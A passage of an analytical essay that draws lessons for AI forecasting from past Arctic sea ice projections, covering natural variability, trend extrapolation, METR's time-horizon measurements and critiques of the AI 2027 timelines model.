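A slowdown also makes a faster decline more likely afterwards. In 2025, the runs with a slowdown had on average 0.6 million square kilometres more ice than other runs of the same models, and most of this excess disappeared within a decade. From 2024 to 2028, their ice shrank about 0.6 million square kilometres per decade faster than in the other runs. Extending the flat trend would therefore underestimate later ice loss, whereas extending the earlier plunge overestimated it.

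#### What if the slowdown isn't chance?

The 20% estimate assumes that the models simulate natural fluctuations realistically and include all the important outside drivers. Outside drivers accounted for the whole slowdown in only two combinations of model and scenario, one with GFDL-ESM2M and one with CESM2. In about half of the others, the loss caused by these drivers slowed slightly, and in the rest it sped up slightly.

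However, all the models could be missing the same outside influence. For example, the standard scenarios do not include the recent increase in northern forest fires. When researchers added recent fire emissions to CESM2, its September ice recovered quickly, but similar experiments with another model seemed to show the opposite. England and colleagues consider it very likely that internal variability contributed to the slowdown in ice loss, but leave open whether outside influences did too.

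Their finding also came after the slowdown. They acknowledged that predicting the slowdown in 2007 or 2012 would have taken "a rather brave person", although earlier work by Kay, Swart and Zhang had shown that one was possible.

### What plays the part of variability in AI

AI progress, like Arctic sea ice loss, has happened only once, but AI forecasters have no simulations to show how differently it could have gone. They can estimate the role of chance only from how far past results scatter around the trend. Notz's findings suggest that these estimates will be too low when the record is short, because slow fluctuations look like part of the trend.

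The timing of releases is one source of variation. If developers release a leading model every two months on average, at random times, the chance of waiting more than six months for the next one is e⁻³, or 5%. Over three years, with about 18 releases, the chance of at least one such gap is about 60%. Real releases are not random, because companies respond to their competitors, and this may produce clusters of releases with longer gaps between them.

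The AI trend also varies because few models set records. Progress in the best available model depends on a few companies, so one failed training run or one unexpectedly good idea can shift the trend by months. The sea ice total covers a whole ocean, which averages out some local variation, though a single stormy summer can still change it considerably.

Noisy tests can also make progress seem to stall. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, and a test overestimates one model's horizon by a factor of two. Steady progress will take another four months to beat that result, and models released in the meantime will seem to show no improvement. The extreme low of 2012 affects the ice record in a similar way. No year has beaten it since, but that is weaker evidence about the trend than it might seem.

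### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters who underestimate luck will give ranges that are too narrow. The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers to predict measurable developments in AI and give a 90% range for each. If the readers had judged their uncertainty well, about one true value in ten would have fallen outside its range. Carlini's 2025 analysis found that many more did, so the readers were overconfident.

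A forecaster's past results show how much wider future ranges should be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side of the central estimate. Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the right answer only 60% of the time. A true 60% range extends only 0.84 standard deviations to either side, so the forecaster should make future ranges about twice as wide.

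A forecaster needs many independent questions to measure this properly, because one surprise can cause several misses at once, as fast progress in language models probably did in the 2022 tournament. Such misses still show that the forecaster gave that surprise too little probability.

A forecaster whose forecast range is too narrow will also misread new data, taking an ordinary lull as proof that the trend has ended and an ordinary burst as proof that it has accelerated.

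### The slowdown claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling.

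A month later, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 76% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, on which the company's GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its gains looked modest beside those of the reasoning models. The reports had been largely right about pretraining, but the commentators were wrong to apply them to AI as a whole.

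The claims returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about an hour for the best model in March. That was a doubling every four to five months, faster than the long-run trend. By May 2026, METR was reporting more than three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, at the stricter standard of 80% success.

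The comparison with sea ice is imperfect because, according to most climate models, greenhouse gases kept melting the ice during its slowdown while natural fluctuations hid the effect. In AI, developers found a new source of gains as an old one weakened. The timing of the new gains still involved some luck. If reasoning models had taken two more years to work, the people who predicted a slowdown in 2024 would have looked right for two years.

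### How long must a lull last?

For a series with random scatter, the uncertainty in a fitted trend is

standard error = σ √(12 / (n³ − n))

where σ is the typical yearly departure from the trend and n is the number of years. Suppose the ice loses 0.5 million square kilometres per decade, the CMIP5 average for 1979 to 2011, with a yearly scatter of 0.5 million. The chance of no loss over seven years is then 30%, close to the 34% that Swart and colleagues found. Over 20 years, the formula gives a chance of only 0.5%, compared with their 5%.

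The formula fails over the longer period because it treats each year's departure from the trend as independent of the others, but ocean fluctuations can last for decades. Some models also have a weaker forced trend. Someone who relied on yearly scatter alone would have concluded far too early that the long-term trend had ended.

A similar calculation for AI compares two models. Suppose that a new model is no better than the record holder released some months earlier. Both measurements contain errors, so the gap between them and the trend has to be larger than the combined error before it means much. The time needed for a gap of two standard errors is

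months = 2√2 × s × d / (1 − q)

Here d is the doubling time in months, s is the typical error for one model in doublings, and q is the new pace of progress as a fraction of the old one (0 for a complete stop, 0.5 for half speed). The √2 accounts for the errors of both models.

| Doubling time | Typical error for one model | Complete stop | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | Factor of 1.5 | 7 months | 14 months |
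| 4.3 months | Factor of 2 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | Factor of 1.5 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | Factor of 2 | 20 months | 40 months |

A complete stop would become visible within one to two years, but a halving of the pace could take more than three years to become visible. Using several models on each side of the comparison would shorten the wait, because the errors would partly cancel.

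The period after GPT-4 shows how the rule works. In METR's original measurements, the time horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. At a doubling time of seven months, the horizon should have doubled twice in those 14 months, but it had not quite doubled once. With a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the threshold is about 1.7 doublings. The shortfall was only a little over one doubling, so even this long lull was not enough to reject the trend. By February 2025, the best model had reached about an hour, which is roughly three and a half doublings in 23 months and close to the original pace.

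The times in the table are minimums, because the formula assumes that the errors of different models are unrelated. A shortage of chips or a widely shared bad idea could slow all the leading developers for years, just as a slow change in the Atlantic affects the ice year after year. Progress might then resume at the old pace after a lull much longer than the times in the table.

The same caution applies to bursts of progress. If the pace of progress doubles, the gap between new models and the old trend grows as fast as it would if progress stopped, so forecasters need to wait just as long before concluding that the trend has changed.

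## Forecasts made by extending a trend

After researchers found that climate models had simulated too little ice loss, some forecasters extended the trend in the satellite record instead, which seemed more empirical. The best-known of these forecasts gave dates that have passed with millions of square kilometres of ice still in place. AI forecasters also rely heavily on one trend, the growth of METR's time horizons, and so far it has worked better for them.

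### Ice-free by 2014 or 2015

In December 2007, the former US vice president Al Gore accepted the Nobel Peace Prize and cited two studies of Arctic summer ice. One put its disappearance less than 22 years away, the other as little as seven. Gavin Schmidt (2025) traces both figures in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*. The longer one probably came from a commentary that noted how badly the models had tracked the ice and gave a rough guess of around 2030. The shorter one came from Wieslaw Maslowski, who ran one of the most detailed sea ice models of the time. He got the date by fitting a straight line to the ice volume that the model had simulated for past years and extending the line to zero.

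Peter Wadhams, an emeritus professor at Cambridge, used ice thickness from PIOMAS, a University of Washington system that combines observations with an ice and ocean model. Wadhams fitted an exponential curve, in which each year's loss exceeds the last by a fixed percentage:

thickness = a − b·e^(ct)

Here t is the year, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Charts from around 2012 showed this curve reaching zero in 2015. At a Royal Society workshop in 2014, Schmidt asked whether the extrapolation had any physical basis. The answer was no, but Wadhams still expected an ice-free summer in 2015. The minimum sea ice extent that year was about 4.4 million square kilometres.

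Maslowski and Wadhams both got early dates partly because they extrapolated volume or thickness. By 2012 the ice had lost about 75% of its volume since the 1980s, but only about half of its September extent. If both losses took 33 years and continued in a straight line, the remaining volume would last 11 more years, until 2023, and the remaining extent would last 33 more, until 2045. The dates can't both be right, because ice with no volume has no extent. At least one of the trends could not stay linear, and a forecaster could have seen this in 2012 without a climate model.

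Schmidt recalls that almost everyone in the field doubted these forecasts from the start. Maslowski's 2007 forecast first appeared in a journal in a 2012 review article, and Schmidt suspects that few reviewers would have found the method credible. Some scientists bet against the most extreme dates and won. So the early forecasts were not a failure of the whole field, although they got far more publicity than the doubts did.

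### Trends, sudden losses and models

More cautious researchers also began to give the observed record more weight than the models. In 2013, James Overland and Muyin Wang compared three ways of predicting the first nearly ice-free summer. Extrapolating ice volume gave about 2020 or earlier. Assuming several more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave about 2030, plus or minus ten years. Climate models gave 2040 or later, even when the researchers used only the runs that lost ice fastest.

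The method based on sudden losses extrapolates from the two record lows, which came five years apart. If a similar drop followed every five to ten years and each permanently removed about a million square kilometres of ice, three more would take the ice from its 2012 low to below the ice-free threshold between 2027 and 2042. The weak point is the assumption that the losses are permanent. In the experiment by Tietsche and colleagues, a model that lost all its summer ice typically regained it within two years. The real ice also recovered after 2012, though only to the level of the preceding years.

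Overland and Wang saw no clear way to choose among the three methods, since the choice depends on how much one trusts data over models, but they leaned towards the data. *Future Arctic climate changes* (Overland, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports their conclusion that a nearly ice-free summer was very likely before 2050 and possible "within a decade or two". The first of those decades has passed. Overland and Wang also acknowledged that they had no reliable numerical estimate for the next few decades, and doubted whether it was valid to compare the fastest model runs with an extrapolation of the observations.

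In a 2022 paper, Diebold and Rudebusch fitted several trend curves to the satellite record and calculated a probability for each future year. In their best-fitting curve, the ice shrank at an increasing rate, while in the average CMIP5 projection the loss gradually slowed. They estimated an almost 60% chance that the Arctic would be nearly ice-free sometime in the 2030s, much earlier than the climate models projected on average. Because the amount of ice cannot fall below zero, they fitted the trend to an imaginary "shadow" amount that could become negative, and treated the real amount as zero whenever the shadow amount was negative. Forecasters of AI benchmark scores could treat the ceiling at 100% in the same way.

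If each tonne of CO2 removes the same area of ice, rising annual emissions make the ice shrink faster each year, which would explain the accelerating curve. This is why Diebold and Rudebusch preferred to relate ice to emissions in their later work. But neither the curve nor the emissions relationship predicted the slowdown. It began around 2005 to 2007, so their test for a break in 2000 was poorly suited to detecting it.

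### Why the ice trend broke

One reason is the growth-thickness feedback, which makes thin ice grow back faster in winter. A textbook formula that the physicist Josef Stefan derived in the 19th century describes it:

(spring thickness)² = (autumn thickness)² + G²

G is the thickness of ice that the same winter would produce on open water. If G is 2 metres, ice that starts the winter 3 metres thick gains 0.6 metres, while ice that starts at 1 metre gains 1.2 metres.

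Now suppose that the sun and the ocean melt m metres every summer. The ice settles at the thickness where winter growth equals summer melt. Setting the spring thickness to h + m, where h is the September thickness, gives

h = (G² − m²) / 2m

The table uses G = 2 metres.

| Summer melt | September thickness | Thinning since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 3.75 m | |
| 1.0 m | 1.50 m | 2.25 m |
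| 1.5 m | 0.58 m | 0.92 m |
| 2.0 m | 0 m | 0.58 m |

A forecaster who extended a straight line through the first two rows would expect the ice to vanish when summer melt reached 1.33 metres, but under the formula it lasts until 2 metres. The early loss is fast because thick ice can grow back only a little, and it slows as the ice thins. Real ice is more complicated, since snow insulates it and the albedo feedback increases summer melt as dark water spreads. But the calculation shows how extrapolating from accurate measurements of past volume can still give a date that is much too early.

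The regrowth of thin ice is probably not the whole explanation. England and colleagues suggest that it contributed, along with changes in the heat the ocean brings to the ice edge, but that internal variability, which seems to have changed sign, played the larger role.

Several studies using different methods have concluded that natural fluctuations contributed at least as much as human influence to the steep loss of the 2000s. If the two contributed equally, each caused 0.7 million of the 1.4 million square kilometres lost per decade between 1993 and 2012. If human influence then continued to remove 0.7 million per decade, the observed loss of about 0.3 million per decade between 2005 and 2024 means that natural fluctuations were adding about 0.4 million square kilometres of ice per decade. These figures are rough, and the two periods overlap, but they suggest that anyone who extended the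 steep trend projected loss at twice the human-caused rate, because the trend included a temporary natural loss.

In one region, a forecast based on a mechanism did better than extending the trend. In 2015, Stephen Yeager and colleagues used the state of the North Atlantic to predict that winter ice loss on the Atlantic side would slow over the following decade, and it did. They had measured a cause of the ice loss and had reason to expect it to change. The longer record also contains a reversal. Arctic sea ice expanded between the 1940s and the 1970s despite rising greenhouse gas emissions, partly because industrial aerosols from Europe and North America cooled the region, and a line fitted to those decades would have predicted more ice.

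### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI trend most often extended in this way comes from METR. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share METR's chart, and a Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

METR starts by paying people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timing them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. In its simplest form,

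p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t equals H, p is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon at 80% success was about five times shorter than at 50%. This corresponds to a k of about 0.86, so a model would still complete about 12% of tasks ten times longer than its horizon.

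METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. AI agents often finish much sooner than a person would. METR also warns that the human times are probably too long, because the people it timed knew less about each project than a professional doing the same work in their own job. For some tasks METR had no reliable timings and used experts' estimates instead.

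ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these weaknesses matter. METR had taken the average time of the people who succeeded and treated it as exact. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

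Both results make sense on a logarithmic chart, where multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind, which the available data could not test. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would understate the progress of recent models.

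A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed part of this easy stretch in 2024, which would have made progress that year look faster than it was. This can't explain fast growth above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that each doubling added roughly the same difficulty.

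### Twenty months of forecasts

In March 2025, a forecaster could extend METR's trend from a horizon of about an hour, using either the long-run doubling time of seven months or the recent one of four. The formula is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon, m is the number of months and d is the doubling time. By November 2026, 20 months later, a seven-month doubling gives 2^2.9, or about 7 hours. A four-month doubling gives 2^5, or 32 hours.

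METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Going from 1 to 27 hours takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The forecast from the recent trend was nearly right, and the forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost four. METR measured the new horizons on newer and harder tasks, so the 1-hour and 27-hour figures don't come from the same test.

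METR estimates that the horizon currently doubles every 3.6 months. If it had doubled at that pace since March 2025, it would now be about 47 hours. The gap between 47 and 27 hours may come from the change of tasks, a slower pace early in the period, or measurement error, which is large enough to explain all of it.

The same exercise gives the opposite ranking for the ice. The ice forecasts below start in 2012 from 4.4 million square kilometres, near the middle of the usual range since 2007, because starting from the record low of 2012 would exaggerate the error. The long-run rate is the loss from 1979 to 2011, and the recent rate is the loss from 1993 to 2012.

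| Forecast | Long-run rate | Recent rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea ice minimum, 2012 to 2026 | 3.2 million km² | 2.4 million km² | 4.6 million km² |
| AI time horizon, March 2025 to November 2026 | 7 hours | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours |

No single rule for choosing which years to extrapolate from would have worked for both sea ice and AI. The recent rate of ice loss included a natural fluctuation that later reversed, whereas the recent rate of AI progress reflected lasting changes, above all reasoning models and the reinforcement learning that produces them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures that seems to coincide with the arrival of these models in 2024.

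Knowing the cause of a recent acceleration is not always enough reason to trust that it will continue. Overland and Wang knew that thinner ice and a darker ocean were amplifying Arctic warming, but they had no measurement of how much of the recent ice loss this explained. AI forecasters in early 2025 were in a similar position. They knew that reasoning models were better, but had only a few models from which to judge how long the gains would continue, so the success of the four-month trend was partly luck.

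#### What forecasters expected along the way

Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In the same month, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against the curve in the widely read scenario AI 2027, which reached four hours by the end of the year. That curve was too steep for 2025, and the 80% horizon was still only about 1.5 hours in April 2026.

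In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, abandoned that forecast in March, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, a doubling in two and a half months. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, so the forecast looks better now than it did in March, although the harder tasks complicate the comparison.

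Cotra had warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the suite, which left few long ones to show where it failed. At a doubling time of four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress.

### Does the line describe useful work?

A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. This also makes tasks like these well suited to reinforcement learning, so models may have improved fastest on the kind of work that METR measures. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

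According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar on evaluation design, where models had been clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish.

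Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, Naam compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length estimated from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

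The larger ratios are probably exaggerated. Naam converted a combined benchmark index into a horizon instead of using one that METR had measured. METR's 27 hours is a horizon at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter, it is between 5 and 6 hours, far below 26.7 hours. That would still be about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Impossible tasks could account for part of the remaining gap, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose that 15% of the requests from a company's employees are impossible for anyone, perhaps because they are unclear. To succeed 80% of the time overall, a model must then succeed on 94% of the rest. In the formula for p, that requires tasks 25 times shorter than H, instead of 5 times shorter. The impossible requests alone would therefore shrink the measured horizon fivefold, even though the model is just as capable.

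The gap also appears to be widening. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would predict. If this continues, the METR trend could hold for years while useful work lags further behind it. Four months is a short record, though, and employees may give better models harder requests, which would hide some of the improvement.

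### Exponential, faster or levelling off

An exponential curve has fitted the METR trend well, but other curves fit nearly as well and give very different forecasts. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of four months. It shows how many months each curve takes to reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (about 2,000 hours).

| Curve | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
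|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 10 | 19 |
| Constant doubling time | 11 | 25 |
| Each doubling takes 20% more time than the last | 12 | 42 |
| S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 500 hours | 13 | Never |

All four curves reach a working month within about three months of one another. The S-shaped curve is especially hard to recognise early. Its growth rate is the exponential rate multiplied by (1 − H/ceiling), so at 27 hours it would be growing only 5% more slowly than an exponential, a difference too small to see in METR's data.

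The estimated doubling time fell from 210 days over the long run to 135 days in 2025 and about 110 days in November 2026, which suggests acceleration. But part of this decline comes from changes to the test, such as METR's expansion of its task collection in January 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests another cause, the use of AI in AI research, which could keep shortening the doubling time.

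Several limits could slow the growth of AI time horizons, including the compute available for reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began with a tiny share of training compute. If that share is 1%, two tenfold increases bring it level with everything else a developer spends on training, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total budget. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

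Money limits how much compute developers can use. Raw training compute has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.4. Unless training runs keep getting longer, spending has to grow about 2.6-fold a year to sustain that trend. At that pace, if a run costs $1 billion today, one five years later would cost more than $100 billion. Developers could stop scaling up earlier because investors refuse to fund them or because they can't get enough chips. Electricity may take longer to get than funding, since a company can raise money in weeks but may wait years for a new power plant or grid connection. If compute growth slowed, progress would not stop at once, because algorithms would still improve.

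Data could run short as well. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute requires about 3.5 times as much text, so three such increases would require more than 40 times as much. The supply of human-written text is limited. Reinforcement learning doesn't require more text in the same way, but it does need tasks whose results can be scored reliably. Developers can produce many such tasks for programming and mathematics, but not yet for choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to judge.

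Any of these limits would bend the trend in capability itself, but the measured trend could bend first, because METR may run out of tasks. Tenfold growth would take the horizon from 27 to about 270 hours by November 2027. If METR wanted three skilled people to attempt each of 50 tasks of that length at $100 an hour, the human timings alone would cost about $4 million. Each person would need nearly seven weeks of full-time work per task. If METR relied on estimated times instead, the newest points on the chart would be even less certain.

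## Tests for these errors in an AI forecast

Forecasters can wait to see whether the trend in time horizons changes, but by then governments and companies may have acted on the forecast. Climate researchers would have to wait until 2050 to check a projection for that year, so they have developed tests that need only past data or the models themselves. The same tests work on an AI forecast published in enough detail, as the scenario AI 2027 was.

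### Hindcasts on unseen data

In a hindcast, researchers fit their method to the early part of a record and compare its forecast with the later part, which they held back. The record sea ice lows of 2007 and 2012 were in effect such a test of the CMIP3 projections, which predate them.

Unseen data is harder to find for later models. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) reviewed how researchers weight or select climate models. They point out that modelling groups also share the data they evaluate their models on, so the satellite record no longer gives any group an independent check. They want anyone who weights or drops models to test the result on data not used to make the choice.

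An AI forecast that fits time horizons should also be checked against something else, such as revenue or the speed of research, because matching one part of the record can make the rest worse. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, summarises a study by Nadja Herger and colleagues that used Australian rainfall as its example. Choosing the set of models that best reproduced one variable made the estimates of other variables worse and the uncertainty ranges too narrow. Choosing a set for each of several variables and merging the results improved both the estimates and the ranges.

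In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016), as in Weigel's seasonal test, weights based on a short record of past forecasts did poorly, partly because they gave useful models little or no weight. Long-range AI forecasts have almost no record on which to base weights.

### Scaling a projection to the observed trend

If models lose ice too slowly, researchers can multiply the projected loss by a correction factor. Kim, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Observationally-constrained projections of an ice-free Arctic even under a low emission scenario*, did this with ten CMIP6 models and three satellite records for 1979 to 2019. They first separated the simulated effects of greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural influences such as volcanoes. Then they estimated how much larger or smaller each effect would have to be to reproduce the observed ice. The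 projection is

ice in year t = C + β × ΔM(t)

where C is the average amount of ice in the models for 1979 to 2019, ΔM(t) is the change they project from that average, and β is the scaling factor for greenhouse gases. Suppose C is 6 million square kilometres and the models project a loss of 3 million by 2050. With a β of 1.3, the loss becomes 3.9 million, which leaves 2.1 million instead of 3 million. The method corrects the rate of loss but keeps the simulated average, so an error in C carries over into the forecast.

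For most months, the best estimate of β was above 1. Without the scaling, the models' average showed the first ice-free September in the 2050s or 2060s, except under the lowest emissions scenario, where September never became ice-free. With the scaling, the first ice-free September came between the 2030s and the 2050s under all four scenarios.

### Testing the method inside the models

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the scaling improves a forecast, using a version of what climate researchers call a perfect-model test. They treated one of their 60 simulations as the real Arctic, estimated β from it using the other nine models, and projected the ice for 2031 to 2050. They then compared the projection with the ice in the chosen simulation, and repeated this for all 60. This kind of test can check a forecast for 2050 today, which a hindcast cannot.

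Depending on emissions, the typical error fell from 0.95–1.39 million square kilometres to 0.71–0.88 million, which is still almost as large as the ice-free threshold. The correlation between the scaled projections and the simulated outcomes was 0.44 to 0.57, so the projections accounted for only about 20% to 33% of the variance between runs.

The test's weakness is that every stand-in for reality comes from the same family of models. If all of them respond too weakly to greenhouse gases, none of the 60 histories resembles the real Arctic, and a method that passes may still fail there. *ClimateBench v2.0* uses a similar test for programs that learn to predict climate from data, and warns that a program may succeed on one climate model by chance, particularly if that model's future differs little from its past.

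### How the selected projections have fared

Soon after the record low of 2007, researchers began to favour models that matched past sea ice. In 2009, Muyin Wang and James Overland selected six CMIP3 models and started their projections from the observed ice of 2007 and 2008. They expected a nearly ice-free September by 2037 and gave it a one in four chance by 2028.

Neither date has passed, but the ice has declined much more slowly than forecast. A steady decline from about 4.5 million square kilometres in 2008 to 1 million in 2037 would have left about 2.3 million by 2026, half the observed 4.60 million. To be ice-free in 2037, the Arctic would now have to lose 3.3 million square kilometres per decade, more than twice the steepest 20-year rate on record. Wang and Overland started from two years when ice was very low partly because of natural variability, so they treated a partly temporary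 loss as permanent.

The slowdown in ice loss also does not match the faster decline projected using Knutti and colleagues' weights. But because there is only one Arctic to observe, we cannot tell from either comparison how much of the miss was due to chance.

It is too early to judge the forecast by Kim and colleagues, whose earliest ice-free date falls in the 2030s. Their scaling factor has probably shrunk since 2019, because the simulated ice has declined while the real ice hardly has. Gavin Schmidt's figures for ice area up to 2024 suggest a ratio of about 1.2, so a correction would still bring the ice-free date forward. The review *Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean* projects that consistently ice-free Septembers will begin between 2035 and 2067, and lists the effect of selecting and rescaling models as an open question.

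### The timelines model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might become superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied the supporting simulation, which estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

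The simpler of two versions starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It extends the horizon to the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs, then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap enough. Finally, it shortens the total time, because better AI should speed up AI research. The program draws most of its inputs at random from ranges and repeats the calculation many times to produce a spread of dates.

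The other version, which the forecasters preferred, starts from a benchmark and adds estimates for several gaps between high scores and real engineering work. With Lifland's inputs, the simple version gave a median date of August 2027 and the other gave December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because the model left out factors that seemed more likely to cause delays.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked through the equations and the code. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and the forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, while disagreeing with most of the larger objections.

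#### One number for driver and response

The doubling time of 4.5 months combines growth in computing power, better algorithms and the response of AI models to both. If companies bought fewer chips than expected, nobody could work out from the doubling time how much later the forecast date should be. The only slowdown in the code is a fixed one after 2029.

The simulation treats AI's help with research separately. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024. METR later ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The forecasters then lowered their estimate for that period. They could make this correction because they had stated the input separately.

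In December 2025 the forecasters published a successor, the AI Futures Model, which relates capability to effective compute and so separates the response from its driver. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a mistake in this model that resembles the climate models' cancelling errors. When the forecasters calibrated the response, they assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research.

Suppose time horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, 0.2 of which comes from AI's help. The true rate is then 2.5 doublings per order of magnitude. A forecaster who ignores AI's help divides by 1.0 instead of 1.2 and gets 3. That estimate still matches the present trend, because 3 × 1.0 equals 2.5 × 1.2, but applying it to the full growth of 1.2 gives 3.6 doublings a year, which is 20% too fast. The forecasters corrected this error in August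 2026. They also acknowledge that effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability.

#### Which numbers came from data

METR's measurements informed the starting horizon and the doubling time. The forecasters chose the other decisive inputs by judgement, including the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland 10 years, partly to allow for the limits of METR's tasks. The table shows how many months the horizon would take to grow from 15 minutes to each length, assuming 167 working hours a month and no speed-up from AI.

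| Required time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 months if the doubling time shrinks, in which case the shape of the curve matters more.

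The preferred version relied less on data than it appeared to. Its first step is to estimate when AI will score 1.5 on the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench, a score the forecasters took to be the level of the best human. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with a ceiling of 2 chosen by the forecasters, and the fit gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the code never used this fit and instead used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

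When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve levelled off near the scores at the time. Lifland replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense, because reference solutions already scored 1. The best score had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, which supports Lifland. A forecaster can infer little about the ceiling of an S-shaped curve until it starts to flatten, and so has to get the ceiling from elsewhere. But titotal was right that readers would assume the chart had produced the dates. The forecasters have since clarified the write-up, and they left RE-Bench out of the successor.

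#### The curve that reaches infinity

In the simple version, Lifland and Jurkovic gave about as much weight to a shrinking doubling time as to a constant one. If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it takes a fraction α less time, the horizon becomes infinite after

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

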